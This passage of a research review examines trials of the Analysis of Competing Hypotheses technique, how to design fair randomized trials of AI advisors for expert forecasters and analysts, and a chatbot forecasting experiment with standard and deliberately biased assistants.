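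ACH has no step for base rates, meaning how likely each hypothesis is before one looks at the evidence. If one multiplies the other percentages but leaves out the tribes' shares of the population, Acanda comes first with 36 percent and Conda second with 33. An analyst who judged all twelve characteristics perfectly but ignored base rates would therefore have named Acanda, which is the rarest tribe and actually the least likely.

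#### Accuracy

After analysing the case, each analyst gave a probability for each of the four tribes. The researchers scored these by mean absolute error, the average gap between an analyst's probabilities and the correct ones. The error was 0.26 (26 percentage points) with ACH and 0.21 without it.

The difference is 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, but fifty people are too few to be sure of it. If ACH made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven (p = .14). The data are consistent with anything from a 0.02 reduction in error with ACH to a 0.11 increase. The trial doesn't prove that ACH does harm, but it makes a large benefit on this kind of task very unlikely.

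The researchers also checked how well analysts ranked the hypotheses, since ACH could be defended as a method for ranking them rather than estimating exact probabilities. The average correlation between an analyst's ranking and the correct one was about the same with ACH (.29) as without it (.24). Nine of the 25 ACH users correctly named Conda as the most likely tribe, compared with eight of the 24 other analysts who gave a conclusion. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

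Neither group did well. They beat random numbers, which would have scored 0.33. But an analyst who ignored the file and wrote 25 percent beside every tribe would have scored about 0.13, much better than the average analyst in either group.

ACH did greatly improve one skill, judging which characteristics were useful. The analysts rated how useful each characteristic was for identifying the tribe, and the researchers compared these ratings with how much each one actually improves the chance of a correct answer. The average correlation was .68 for ACH users and .17 for the others. ACH makes analysts consider each characteristic against every hypothesis, and this seems to have taught them which ones matter.

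That insight did not make them more accurate. Analysts without ACH who judged usefulness better also gave better probabilities (usefulness scores and errors correlated at −.42), but among ACH users the correlation was only −.10. A likely explanation is that ACH users work through the matrix row by row, then have only a crude sum to combine each column into a judgment about one hypothesis. The finding surprised the researchers and came from a small sample, so it needs replication.

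#### How the analysts worked

Dhami and colleagues also studied the analysts' written notes, which show how each of them reached a conclusion.

| What the analyst did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Considered all twelve characteristics | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Took account of how well the evidence separates the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
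| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Gave two or more tribes the same rank | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |

The ACH users were more thorough in the ways their training covered, but much more likely to ignore the base rates, which it didn't cover. At the end, they often could not tell which hypothesis was more likely, partly because ACH turns exact percentages into ratings on a five-point scale.

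Many analysts did part of ACH without any training. Of the 25 untrained analysts, 20 reorganised the information they had received, and 16 of those drew a matrix. Fourteen of the matrices had hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, as in ACH. So the trial did not really compare structured analysis with pure intuition.

ACH's distinctive rule is to count only the evidence against each hypothesis, but just five of the 25 trained analysts did so. Nineteen added up the evidence on both sides, as most untrained analysts did. The trained analysts who ignored the rule were probably right to, but as a result the trial tested ACH as analysts use it rather than as Heuer designed it.

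### Correcting the numbers afterwards

The same trial tested two ways of improving judgments that require nothing from the analysts. The first relies on the fact that the four probabilities should add up to 100 percent, because the captive belongs to exactly one tribe. The analysts' probabilities added up to 154 percent on average without ACH and 177 percent with it. People often make this mistake when they consider several possibilities one at a time, because each looks plausible on its own. When the analysts judged only whether the captive came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two probabilities added up to nearly 100 percent.

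The researchers corrected each analyst's four numbers by replacing them with the closest set that adds up to 100 percent, which they call coherentizing. For example, 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent add up to 120, so the method takes 5 points off each and leaves 15, 25, 35 and 25. The correction cut the average error of all fifty analysts by 35 percent, from 0.23 to 0.15. It helped the ACH users about twice as much as the others and left almost no difference between the groups, so the extra error with ACH came mostly from totals above 100 percent. Dividing each number by the total instead worked slightly better, with an error of 0.13.

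The researchers then averaged the corrected answers. The average of all fifty had an error of 0.09, 61 percent below the original 0.23. Averaging just three analysts' answers produced most of the improvement. Giving more weight to analysts whose original numbers were more coherent did not help.

But averaging random answers reduced the error by about as much. Random sets of four probabilities that add up to 100 percent have an error of 0.21. Averaging more of them moves the result toward 25 percent for each tribe, which has an error of about 0.13 and requires no knowledge of the case. Much of the 61 percent reduction therefore comes from moving toward equal probabilities. Only the last part, from 0.13 to 0.09, has to come from what the analysts knew. They did know something, because averaging more analysts steadily improved the ranking of the four tribes, while averaging random answers did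 not.

These methods cost far less than a training course, and so does recalibration, the formula that corrected the underconfident forecasts. These results do not show how well coherentizing would work on real intelligence questions, because the trial used one case with one set of correct probabilities, and an analyst on the job often cannot list all the hypotheses.

### What other experiments found

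The best result for a structured technique comes from one of the earliest studies, published in 2000 by Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant. He tried structured hypothesis testing with analysts at American military intelligence centres. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the structured approach had a significant advantage, but Artner and colleagues report that accuracy improved markedly in one of Folker's two experiments and hardly at all in the other.

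Brant Cheikes, Paul Lehner and colleagues tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias. They gave people evidence that first favoured one hypothesis and later another, and measured how much people's confidence in their early favourite affected how they interpreted the later evidence. ACH reduced this bias in people with no background in intelligence but not in experienced analysts, partly because the analysts showed less bias to begin with. It didn't make either group more willing to change their minds. The researchers published a report in 2004 and a journal article with the same title in 2008 that seem to describe the same experiment. It had only 24 participants across four conditions, so neither the benefit for novices nor the lack of one for analysts is reliable.

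Later experiments were larger. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested 227 Canadian university graduates on evidence closer to what an investigator sees. Each participant judged whether the suspect in each of six graffiti cases was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check, which used words like "likely", and claims from two informants. The informants were graded using NATO's system, and the grades ranged from A1 (a completely reliable source with a credible claim) to F3 (a source of unknown reliability with a possibly true claim).

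These cases had no correct answers, so Karvetski and Mandel measured whether people's judgments were consistent with one another. ACH users did no better on any of the measures. For one measure, the six cases formed three pairs that had the same evidence but swapped the two hypotheses, so a consistent person should have given mirror-image answers. The typical gap between paired answers was 0.22 with ACH and 0.18 without. The difference is small (p = .051), but one would expect a technique meant to make reasoning more systematic to narrow the gap.

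The ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. If a participant thought an F3 informant was right half the time, the informant's claim had no evidential value. Yet such claims counted about 30 percent as much in the matrix as claims the participant considered certain, so three or four of these informants could cancel out one excellent source. The researchers did not collect ratings from people working without ACH, who may have made the same mistake.

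Martha Whitesmith's 2019 experiment, which Karvetski and Mandel summarise, found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrives. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) taught ACH to some of 191 law students and gave the rest information about cognitive bias. All the students then read about a suspect and chose which questions to investigate. Both groups mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect and became less convinced of the suspect's guilt, and their ratings of guilt did not differ. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix. ACH had little bias to remove, since the students who were not taught it were already looking for evidence against guilt. These two results help avoid relying on one research team, since Mandel helped run many of the other recent tests.

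Even the layout of the ACH matrix may be a mistake. Dhami and others gave 161 staff and students at a British university the same evidence as text, as a standard ACH matrix, or as a matrix with hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns. In one problem, one hypothesis looked best only to someone who ignored the evidence against it. People given the matrix with hypotheses in rows were significantly less likely to choose that hypothesis than people given the other formats, possibly because they could read all the evidence on a hypothesis in a single row.

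Working analysts may not need much protection from confirmation bias. When 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets worked through four problems, two thirds weighed the evidence on both sides, 19 percent relied only on supporting evidence, and 15 percent relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH prescribes. Nearly everyone who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. Only three of the nine people who relied on contrary evidence alone did. Nine people is a small sample, but anyone who ignores supporting evidence will also ignore changes in its credibility.

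### What a shared technique does to a group

None of these experiments directly measured whether analysts who use the same technique make the same mistakes. Another 2020 experiment, by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, came closest. Mock analysts gave probabilities before and after using ACH. Their averaged probabilities were more accurate before ACH than after, and the difference grew as the researchers averaged more people's estimates.

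If ACH had only added random noise, the difference would have shrunk in larger groups, so ACH probably gave people a shared bias. This could have happened through neglect of the base rates in the Zuma case, which 22 of the 25 analysts who used ACH ignored, compared with 12 of the 25 who didn't use it. Ignoring the base rates makes Acanda look too likely, so analysts who do so err in the same direction.

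ACH users also counted the same evidence twice. In the experiment with Irwin, two items were perfectly correlated, so the second added no information, but people tended to rate them as if they were independent. They did this even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. An analyst who entered the answers of two similar AI advisors in separate rows would probably make the same mistake.

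### The case for structured techniques

Defenders of structured techniques have replies to these results, and some of them are good.

Stephen Coulthart gave the most favourable assessment in a 2017 review of twelve core techniques, judging that ACH was effective and had a "highly credible evidence base". Critics reply that the studies then available were small, often had no suitable control group and almost never measured accuracy, and they seem to be right. His review also came before the results of the British trial and the larger experiments that followed it.

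Others argue that accuracy is the wrong measure. Heuer said in a 2009 lecture that circumstances change after an analyst makes a judgment, and that it is hard to say whether a single probability was accurate. He preferred to judge techniques by the quality of the analysis. Accuracy is hard to judge from one forecast but much easier to judge from hundreds, as the scoring of strategic forecasts showed. A team funded by the research agency of US intelligence ran an experiment closer to Heuer's preference, scoring the quality of people's reasoning in a web application. It compared unaided reasoning, a typical technique with a set sequence of steps, and a more flexible tool called TRACE. People who used TRACE reasoned better than those in both other conditions. A looser structure may therefore help where ACH does not, although this experiment did not measure accuracy.

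Transparency is a better argument for ACH. An analyst who fills in a matrix leaves a record that colleagues can check, which is partly why Heuer recommended ACH for controversial questions. Dhami and colleagues object that this record may be misleading. Only one of the 25 ACH users applied the rating scale consistently, and nine reached final conclusions that did not match their own matrices. All 16 untrained analysts whose notes allowed a comparison reached conclusions that matched those notes. But the researchers could check only 16 of the 25 untrained analysts, because the other nine left no scores, while they could check every ACH user. This supports the argument for transparency, since a supervisor could see that an analyst's matrix pointed to one tribe and the conclusion to another, and ask why.

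Artner and colleagues raise the question of teamwork, since agencies intend the techniques for groups but most experiments test individuals working alone. A matrix could show a team which piece of evidence its members disagree about, but there is little evidence on whether the techniques help teams. In a 2008 experiment by Convertino and colleagues, nine teams of three students used a version of ACH for groups. All the teams showed some confirmation bias, and it was stronger when the members started out with similar beliefs. Every team used ACH, so the experiment can't show whether the technique helped. It does suggest that a team gains more from members who disagree at the start than from a shared matrix.

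Defenders also point out that many analysts in the trials did not use ACH properly. But an agency deciding whether to pay for training needs to know what analysts will do afterwards, so tests of imperfect use are the relevant ones. Analysts often resist ACH. According to Dhami and colleagues, army intelligence officers in a 2007 study resisted using it even after training and repeated instructions. British Defence Intelligence also departs from ACH. In its manual, it tells analysts to ask how likely the evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, score the answer from 0 to 4 and add up the scores. This method is better than ACH because it counts supporting evidence.

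The strongest objection is that the tasks were artificial. Intelligence analysts don't get a complete list of hypotheses, exact percentages or a captive who has taken truth serum. Dhami and colleagues reply that a technique that doesn't help with a simple, tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one, and Karvetski and Mandel found no benefit with vaguer evidence either. This is a good reply about rating and adding up evidence, but a weaker one about the first step of ACH, thinking of the hypotheses. The British trial supplied all four possible tribes, so 23 of the 25 ACH users and all 25 of the others listed them, which left ACH no room to do better. Analysts sometimes fail in real cases because nobody thought of the right answer, and a rule that makes them list alternatives might help even if the scoring that follows is useless.

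The evidence on that possibility is thin. In the RAND review, writers who used structured techniques considered more outcomes in their reports, but they had chosen to use the techniques, so the techniques may not explain the difference. In experiments published in 2012 and 2013, Kretz and colleagues counted the hypotheses that 27 junior engineers came up with. Those using ACH did not consistently produce more than those using two other techniques, neither of which is mainly a tool for testing hypotheses.

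## How to test an AI advisor fairly

The British trial of ACH is a good model for testing AI advisors because it had random assignment, a control group and a known answer. But it had only 25 analysts in each group, used a single case, and could not show whether ACH users made the same mistakes as one another.

Testing an AI advisor brings extra problems. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running human uplift studies, which are trials that measure how much AI improves people's work. The interviews, held in summer 2025, covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomized. Six concerned biology, and seven tested whether AI could help someone cause serious harm, so much of this experience comes from settings unlike expert analysis. The interviews show what goes wrong in these trials but not how often.

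### Choosing the experts and the control group

Researchers should randomly assign experts to the advisor or a control group, because experts who volunteer for a new tool may be keener or better to begin with. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, describes how a comparison without random assignment can mislead. Stastny and Lehner compared ordinary intelligence reports with a prediction market, in which American analysts bet on future events over a classified network. The market seemed more accurate, but its users had volunteered and picked their own questions, while analysts who write reports mostly work on what their managers and clients need.

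The reports also gave no probabilities to score, so five outside analysts read them and estimated the probability each one implied. Those estimates had a mean Brier score of 0.252, compared with 0.188 for the market. The analysts' own forecasts, made before they read the reports, scored 0.194, about as good as the market. So the reports may have looked bad mainly because it is hard to extract a number from prose. Mandel proposes giving the same questions to analysts using conventional methods and to the market, with some analysts stating probabilities from the start.

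The participants should be experts, even though they are expensive. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues about recruiting law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Results from students can be misleading about experts. For example, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) seemed to reduce confirmation bias in novices but not in analysts.

The control group should keep its usual tools. In the British trial, most of the untrained analysts drew a matrix of their own. The trial was still useful because an agency paying for a course needs to know what it adds to the things analysts already do. With AI, the usual tools may include a chatbot. A trial whose control group has no AI shows whether experts should use AI. If an agency's analysts already have a chatbot, the control group should have it too, so that the trial shows whether the new advisor is better.

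### What to measure

A fair test should measure accuracy first. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) reported in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) made analysts much better at judging which evidence was useful but no more accurate. A trial that scored only their handling of evidence would have made ACH look successful. Participants in AI trials inevitably know whether they are using AI, and their expectations may change how they work. Scoring forecasts against events with a Brier score doesn't remove that effect, but it does prevent graders who are impressed by fluent writing from affecting the results.

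Researchers should check whether an AI advisor makes analysts underconfident as well as overconfident. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, criticise agencies for warning analysts about overconfidence while practically ignoring underconfidence. If a test checks only for overconfidence, an advisor that made every forecast more cautious might look like an improvement even though its forecasts were less informative to decision-makers. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are, so few would notice the problem.

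The trial must include cases where the advice is wrong. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomized experiment with trainee teachers. Good recommendations raised their accuracy above that of a group without AI. When they saw a misleading recommendation before making their own judgment, their odds of a correct answer were only 0.58 times those of the group without AI. If that group was right half the time, this means a drop from 50 to 37 percent. (The groups also differed in how they reviewed their answers, so not all of the drop is necessarily due to the advice.)

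Researchers also need to know how often the advisor is wrong in ordinary use. Suppose good advice raises experts' accuracy by 20 points and bad advice lowers it by 30. An advisor that is right 90 percent of the time then produces an average gain of 15 points. In a trial where half the advice is wrong, the same advisor would produce an average loss of 5 points. Researchers should therefore score cases with good and bad advice separately and weight the results by the advisor's real error rate.

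Experts should record a judgment before they see the advice, so that researchers can tell who changed their mind and whether the change helped. But recording a judgment can change the outcome. The trainee teachers who judged first did about as well with misleading advice as the group without AI. A trial that always asks for a first judgment may therefore make an advisor look safer than it would be in offices where people open the chatbot first. Trials should include two AI groups, one that judges first and one that sees the advice immediately.

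To measure error correlation, researchers should give every expert the same questions and compare how closely pairs of experts' errors match in a group with AI and a group without it. Questions that are hard for everyone raise the correlation in both groups, so only the difference between the groups is informative about AI's effect. A correlation across cases can't be calculated from a single case, as in the British trial. Even with 100 questions, the correlation for one pair is uncertain by about 0.2 either way, although averaging over many pairs reduces this uncertainty.

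Researchers can measure collective accuracy without recruiting extra participants. Mandel and colleagues drew 1,000 random groups of each size they tested, from one analyst to 49, and scored each group's average answer. Repeating this calculation separately for experts with and without AI would show whether the advisor makes individuals more accurate but groups less accurate.

The researchers should also score the AI alone on the same questions, to find out whether the experts add anything to its answers. Some months later, they should take the advisor away and give everyone new questions. Experts who learned from the AI should still do better than the control group. If the experts who had the AI do worse, they may have lost skills, as Pfaff fears will happen to junior analysts.

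### How many experts a trial needs

The power of a trial is the probability that it detects an effect that exists. In the British trial, analysts without ACH did better than those with it by about 0.45 standard deviations. If an AI advisor improved accuracy by that much, an expert with the advisor would beat an expert without it about 62 percent of the time, which would be a worthwhile gain.

With n experts in each group, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations, or 0.28 when n is 25. A difference is conventionally considered statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error, which here is 0.57. If the true effect is 0.45, only about a third of such trials will produce a significant difference, and those that do will exaggerate the effect because the difference must be at least 0.57 to be significant.

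For 80 percent power, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true effect in standard deviations, 1.96 is the number of standard errors required for significance, and 0.84 is the extra margin needed for the trial to reach significance four times out of five.

| True effect (d) | Power with 25 per group | Experts per group for 80% power |
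|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 79% | 25 |
| 0.45 | 34% | 78 |
| 0.3 | 18% | 175 |
| 0.2 | 11% | 393 |

The median study covered in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants. Split into two equal groups, a sample of that size gives about 65 percent power to detect an effect of 0.45 standard deviations.

Asking each expert more questions is often cheaper than finding more experts. The formula for averaging judges with correlated errors also applies to one person's scores on several questions. If those scores correlate at 0.2, the average over ten questions has only 0.28 of the variance of a single score. An effect of 0.45 standard deviations on a single score becomes 0.85 standard deviations on the average, and about 22 experts per group are enough to detect it. This assumes that the advisor helps about equally on every question. If it helps on some and harms on others, the trial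 needs enough questions to represent both kinds.

A fair test also needs questions that experts know something about. When Mandel and colleagues shuffled each analyst's four probabilities at random among the tribes, the average error rose only from 0.13 to 0.16. The analysts had so little idea which tribe was more likely that the trial had little chance of detecting a difference between methods, which a small pilot would have revealed.

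### What is new with AI

An AI model, unlike ACH, may change during a trial. A researcher preparing a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that the same model was refusing many more requests than when planning started. If a change reaches all participants at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result combines the effects of two advisors. If participants take part in different weeks, some use the model before the change and others after it.

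Developers could keep an AI advisor from changing during a study by guaranteeing researchers a frozen version. Researchers can also use a model whose weights they can download and keep. Or they can save the advice beforehand and show everyone the same text, which makes it easy to include known mistakes. But then participants can't ask the follow-up questions they would ask in practice.

It is also harder to keep the control group from using the treatment in an AI trial than in a trial of ACH. The untrained British analysts could only improvise a rough version of ACH. Dhami and colleagues note that in some earlier experiments, members of the control group already knew ACH and may have used it. In an AI trial, an expert in the control group can get nearly the full treatment by using AI on a phone. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with drug trials, where patients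 who are not given the drug probably can't get it.

If 40 percent of the control group secretly use an equally good AI, an effect of 0.45 shrinks to 0.27, and the trial needs about 215 experts per group instead of 78. The interviewees suggested locked-down laptops, monitoring, and letting people admit after the trial, without penalty, that they used AI. Some researchers remove those who cheated from the results, but this is risky because they may be the ones who were struggling, and removing them would then make the control group look better than it was. Researchers who do this should also publish the result with everyone counted in their original group.

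Skill with AI varies too. An interviewee at an AI company expected complete novices to gain little from it but thought the same people might do much better after six months of learning. Researchers can record participants' experience, give them all some practice, and spread the skilled users evenly between the groups. They should also decide in advance whether they want to know how experts do with AI now or how they will do after a few years of using it.

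Results also go out of date quickly. Reviewers may ask for a newer model, but, as one interviewee pointed out, researchers can't rerun a trial with people as easily as they can rerun a benchmark. They can rerun the part where the AI answers alone, provided the new model hasn't learned the outcomes in training. The record of how far experts moved toward good and bad advice may stay useful longer than the model's own scores, although experts could well trust a better model more.

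Agencies could save time by turning their own roll-outs into trials. Organisations rarely give everyone a new tool at once, so they could choose at random who gets it first. The CIA, which expects to have AI coworkers on all its analytic platforms within two years, could draw lots to decide which teams get them first. Assigning whole teams also makes it less likely that people with the tool will share its answers with the control group. But it takes more people, because teammates tend to score alike. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' scores, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, from 78 to about 148 per group.

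### Rival one: an hour of training

An AI advisor that beats unaided experts may still be a poor purchase if something cheaper, such as a short course in probability, works as well. The evidence for such courses comes from randomized trials that the Good Judgment Project ran during a forecasting tournament. The US intelligence community's research agency began the tournament in 2011, and five university groups competed to predict world events. The Good Judgment Project won.

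In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe the tournament's first two years, which included 199 questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. They assigned some volunteers to a 45-minute online course in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average estimates from polls, models and experts, and to watch for overconfidence. Others took a course on imagining more possible futures, much like the training intelligence agencies already give. The rest got no training.

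Both courses improved accuracy, and the probability course helped more. Among first-year volunteers working alone, forecasts made in the middle two weeks that a question was open had a mean Brier score of 0.20 without training and 0.18 with the probability course. (These are half the project's scores, which use a scale from 0 to 2.) Calibration and discrimination both improved, and the benefit lasted through a season of eight to ten months.

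*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers all four years of the training. The course changed from year to year but never took more than an hour.

| Season | Untrained (people) | Trained (people) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.21 (152) | 0.19 (119) | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 0.195 (194) | 0.17 (205) | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.17 (116) | 0.16 (97) | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.19 (131) | 0.175 (102) | 7% |

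These figures include only people who attempted more than 30 questions, and Mellers and colleagues report that training led people to attempt fewer in the first year. The cut-off may therefore have removed more of the less committed people from the trained group, which would make the training look more effective than it was. But Mellers and colleagues also found that training helped when nearly all the participants were included, so the cut-off can't explain all of the benefit.

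The course teaches the use of base rates, which ACH leaves out. In the fourth year, forecasts that people justified by comparison with similar past events were more accurate than others. But people chose when to make such comparisons, so this doesn't prove that the comparisons helped. Intelligence analysts may not gain as much as the volunteers, who were overconfident. When the volunteers were certain of an outcome early in the period a question was open, they were right only about 70 percent of the time.

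Working in teams helped even more than training. In the middle two weeks of the second year, untrained people in teams scored 0.16, compared with 0.195 for untrained people working alone (lower is better). So talking to colleagues is another alternative to an AI advisor, though these scores don't show whether teammates' errors became more alike.

The tournament also shows why a trial needs many questions. One question was whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent and lowered their estimates over the following weeks. Then, on 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. A trial with only this question would have suggested that training and teamwork make forecasts worse.

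Comparing an AI advisor directly with an hour's training course requires a large trial. If the course improves accuracy by 0.3 standard deviations and the advisor by 0.45, detecting the 0.15 difference takes about 700 experts per group. A smaller trial should still include a training group, because it could detect an advisor that does much better or worse than the course.

### Rival two: correcting the forecasts

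Recalibration takes none of the experts' time. Mandel and Barnes scored forecasts from 15 analysts in the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. Their recalibration formula converts a probability into odds, raises the odds to a power, and converts the result back. They tried powers from 1 to 3, and 2.2 worked best. At that power, a forecast of 75 percent, or odds of 3 to 1, becomes about 11 to 1, or 92 percent.

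The Brier score is the uncertainty of the questions minus discrimination plus calibration error. For the original forecasts, that is 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074. The recalibration formula never gives two different forecasts the same value, so discrimination stays the same while the calibration error falls to about 0.002. The new Brier score is 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.002 = 0.060, an improvement of about a fifth. An AI advisor would have to improve these analysts' forecasts by that much just to match the recalibration formula.

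Mandel and Barnes also made a version for the unit's own scale, which has only nine values. It raises 60 percent to 75 percent, 75 percent to 90 percent, and 90 percent to 100 percent, and it works nearly as well. But few agencies would want to call an event certain when their analyst had said 90 percent.

The power of 2.2 came from the analysts' own forecasts, so Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study theirs before copying the method. It would have made the overconfident tournament volunteers' forecasts worse. It could also backfire if policymakers already know that a unit is too cautious and mentally adjust its forecasts, because the forecasts would then be corrected twice. To avoid fitting the formula to the answers they score, researchers running a trial can tune it on the control group's answers to half the questions and apply it to the other half. Averaging the control group's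 answers takes just as little effort and gives the trial a third baseline.

### A checklist for the trial

- Draw lots to put experts, or whole teams, into four groups: usual tools, usual tools plus probability training, AI advice after a recorded judgment, and AI advice straight away.
- Recruit about 78 experts per group (312 in all), more if whole teams are assigned together, or fewer if each expert answers many questions.
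- Give everyone the same questions, and ask for numerical probabilities.
- Include wrong advice, and score those cases separately.
- Freeze the AI model, and save everything it tells the experts.
- Log the control group's use of AI, and publish results with everyone counted in their original group.
- Score accuracy, and check for both overconfidence and underconfidence.
- Compare error correlations between the groups, and score the average answers of random sets of experts.
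- Score the AI alone, and score the control group's answers after recalibration and averaging.
- Test everyone again, months later, without the advisor.

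## Trials with forecasters and intelligence analysts

Forecasts are among the easiest expert judgments to test because they can be checked against what happens. Large trials of AI advice on forecasting have mostly involved members of the public. Trials with intelligence analysts are few and small, and in them researchers have mostly scored the quality of participants' work or its agreement with senior analysts, not whether participants' judgments came true.

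### A chatbot for 991 forecasters

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, report the most informative trial of a chatbot as a forecasting advisor. On 21 November 2023, people recruited online predicted six figures for the end of December: the value of an American index of transport shares, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea, the computing power of the Bitcoin network, the number of commercial flights in operation, the number of AI papers posted to a preprint site, and the price of a dollar in roubles. No model could have learned the answers in training because they were not yet known.

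The researchers randomly gave each person one of three chatbots.

- The superforecasting assistant was GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model. Its instructions came from research on superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments. They told it to start from base rates, weigh the arguments on both sides and give a range.
- The biased assistant was the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates.
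- The control group's chatbot was an older, much weaker model with instructions not to give any forecasts.

Everyone had to exchange at least one message with their chatbot and could send up to 25. The researchers measured how far each answer was from the true figure and trimmed the most extreme errors. They then divided each error by the spread of the control group's errors, so that errors on share prices could be compared with errors on numbers of migrants.

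| Error (lower is better) | Control | Superforecasting assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average person, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group median, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, the superforecasting assistant cut the average person's error by 24 percent, and the biased assistant cut it by 28 percent. Without the Bitcoin question, the reductions were 41 and 29 percent. Both assistants beat the control in both analyses, but the superforecasting assistant did better than the biased one only when the Bitcoin question was excluded, which the researchers decided to try after seeing the data.

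Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, because Schoenegger and colleagues wanted all participants to engage with the questions equally. The 24 percent therefore measures the advantage of a strong model that forecasts over a weak one that refuses to, though they argue that the weak model gave people little help. They accept that their data cannot rule out that people would have done better with no AI, but they think this unlikely. They also left out 161 of the 1,152 people who signed up, including those who never used their chatbot. If the weak chatbot put off a different kind of person than the strong ones did, the groups were no longer quite comparable.

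### Why bad advice helped

When the researchers asked the biased assistant the six questions directly, it overestimated every figure, and the superforecasting assistant came closer on all six. Yet the biased assistant's users did better than the control group on five of the questions.

| Question | Biased assistant's own answer | Its users' error | Control group's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport shares | 13% too high | 0.41 | 0.89 |
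| Migrants arriving by sea | 471% too high | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Bitcoin computing power | 57% too high | 1.47 | 1.99 |
| Commercial flights | 46% too high | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| AI papers | 322% too high | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Roubles per dollar | 70% too high | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Most people have no idea how many commercial flights operate in a day, and they could enter any number. Someone who might otherwise be wrong by a factor of ten gains a lot from an answer that is 46 percent too high. The exchange rate is easier to forecast, because anyone can look up today's rate and guess that it won't move much. Bad advice could therefore do more harm on that question, and the biased assistant's users did worse than the control group. The question about AI papers fits this explanation less well, since an answer four times too high still helped.

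The Bitcoin question was an extreme case. It asked for the network's hash rate, a measure of computing power, which was in the hundreds of millions. Many people seem to have confused it with the price of a bitcoin, which was in the tens of thousands of dollars. The biased assistant always erred upward, which helped people who started far too low. Its users' median answer was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups, and much closer to the truth.

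The superforecasting assistant's own answer to this question was only 49 percent too low. Its users would have done far better by copying it, which means many of them either didn't ask it the question or didn't use its answer.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest another explanation, that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model makes people think harder. That may be true, but the trial can't separate this effect from the benefit of receiving a number, because the control chatbot was both weaker and instructed not to forecast.

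### Did weaker forecasters gain more?

In several kinds of work, including customer support and writing, AI has helped the least skilled people most. Schoenegger and colleagues expected the same in forecasting but did not find it. The difference in benefit between the more and less skilled halves of the participants was 0.00 for both assistants, with a standard error of 0.06.

With that standard error, the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.17, which is large relative to the superforecasting assistant's average benefit of 0.21. It would probably have detected a gain of 0.29 for the weaker half and 0.12 for the stronger half, but it could easily have missed a smaller difference.

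The measure of skill was also crude. It was based on three quick questions and on guesses about how other participants would answer them. One question was whether an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more would happen anywhere in the world before the end of the year, though earthquakes that strong happen almost daily. In the control group, the "high-skill" half did only 0.06 better on the main questions, which could be chance, so the measure can't show much about whether better forecasters benefit less.

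### Did the crowd lose its diversity?

Schoenegger and colleagues also predicted that the assistants would make forecasts more alike and so reduce the accuracy of the group's combined answer. They tested this using each group's median forecast and found no consistent harm.

Across all six questions, the group with the biased assistant had the most accurate median forecast. Without the Bitcoin question, its median was by far the least accurate. The assistant's users were individually 29 percent more accurate than the control group, but the error of their median was almost twice as large (0.28 against 0.15). The averaging formula predicts this danger when an advisor gives all its users the same bias. The superforecasting assistant helped both the individuals and the crowd, and the error of its group's median was 0.11, compared with 0.15 for the control group.

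Schoenegger and colleagues present these medians as the accuracy of the group's median forecast, but their description also fits a median of individual errors. In that case, the biased assistant kept people from making wild guesses but made the typical person less accurate, which would still be a reason to be cautious about averages.

The test had limits as a measure of diversity. It did not measure the spread of forecasts or the correlation between people's errors. It used only six questions, which is very few regardless of the number of participants, and the result reversed when one was removed. The groups had hundreds of members, so their medians can reveal a common bias but provide little evidence about a team of five analysts. Each person had a separate conversation with a model that varies its answers, so two users could get different numbers. Analysts at an agency who all read the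 same machine-written estimate would have more input in common than these participants did.

### IARPA's SAGE and REASON

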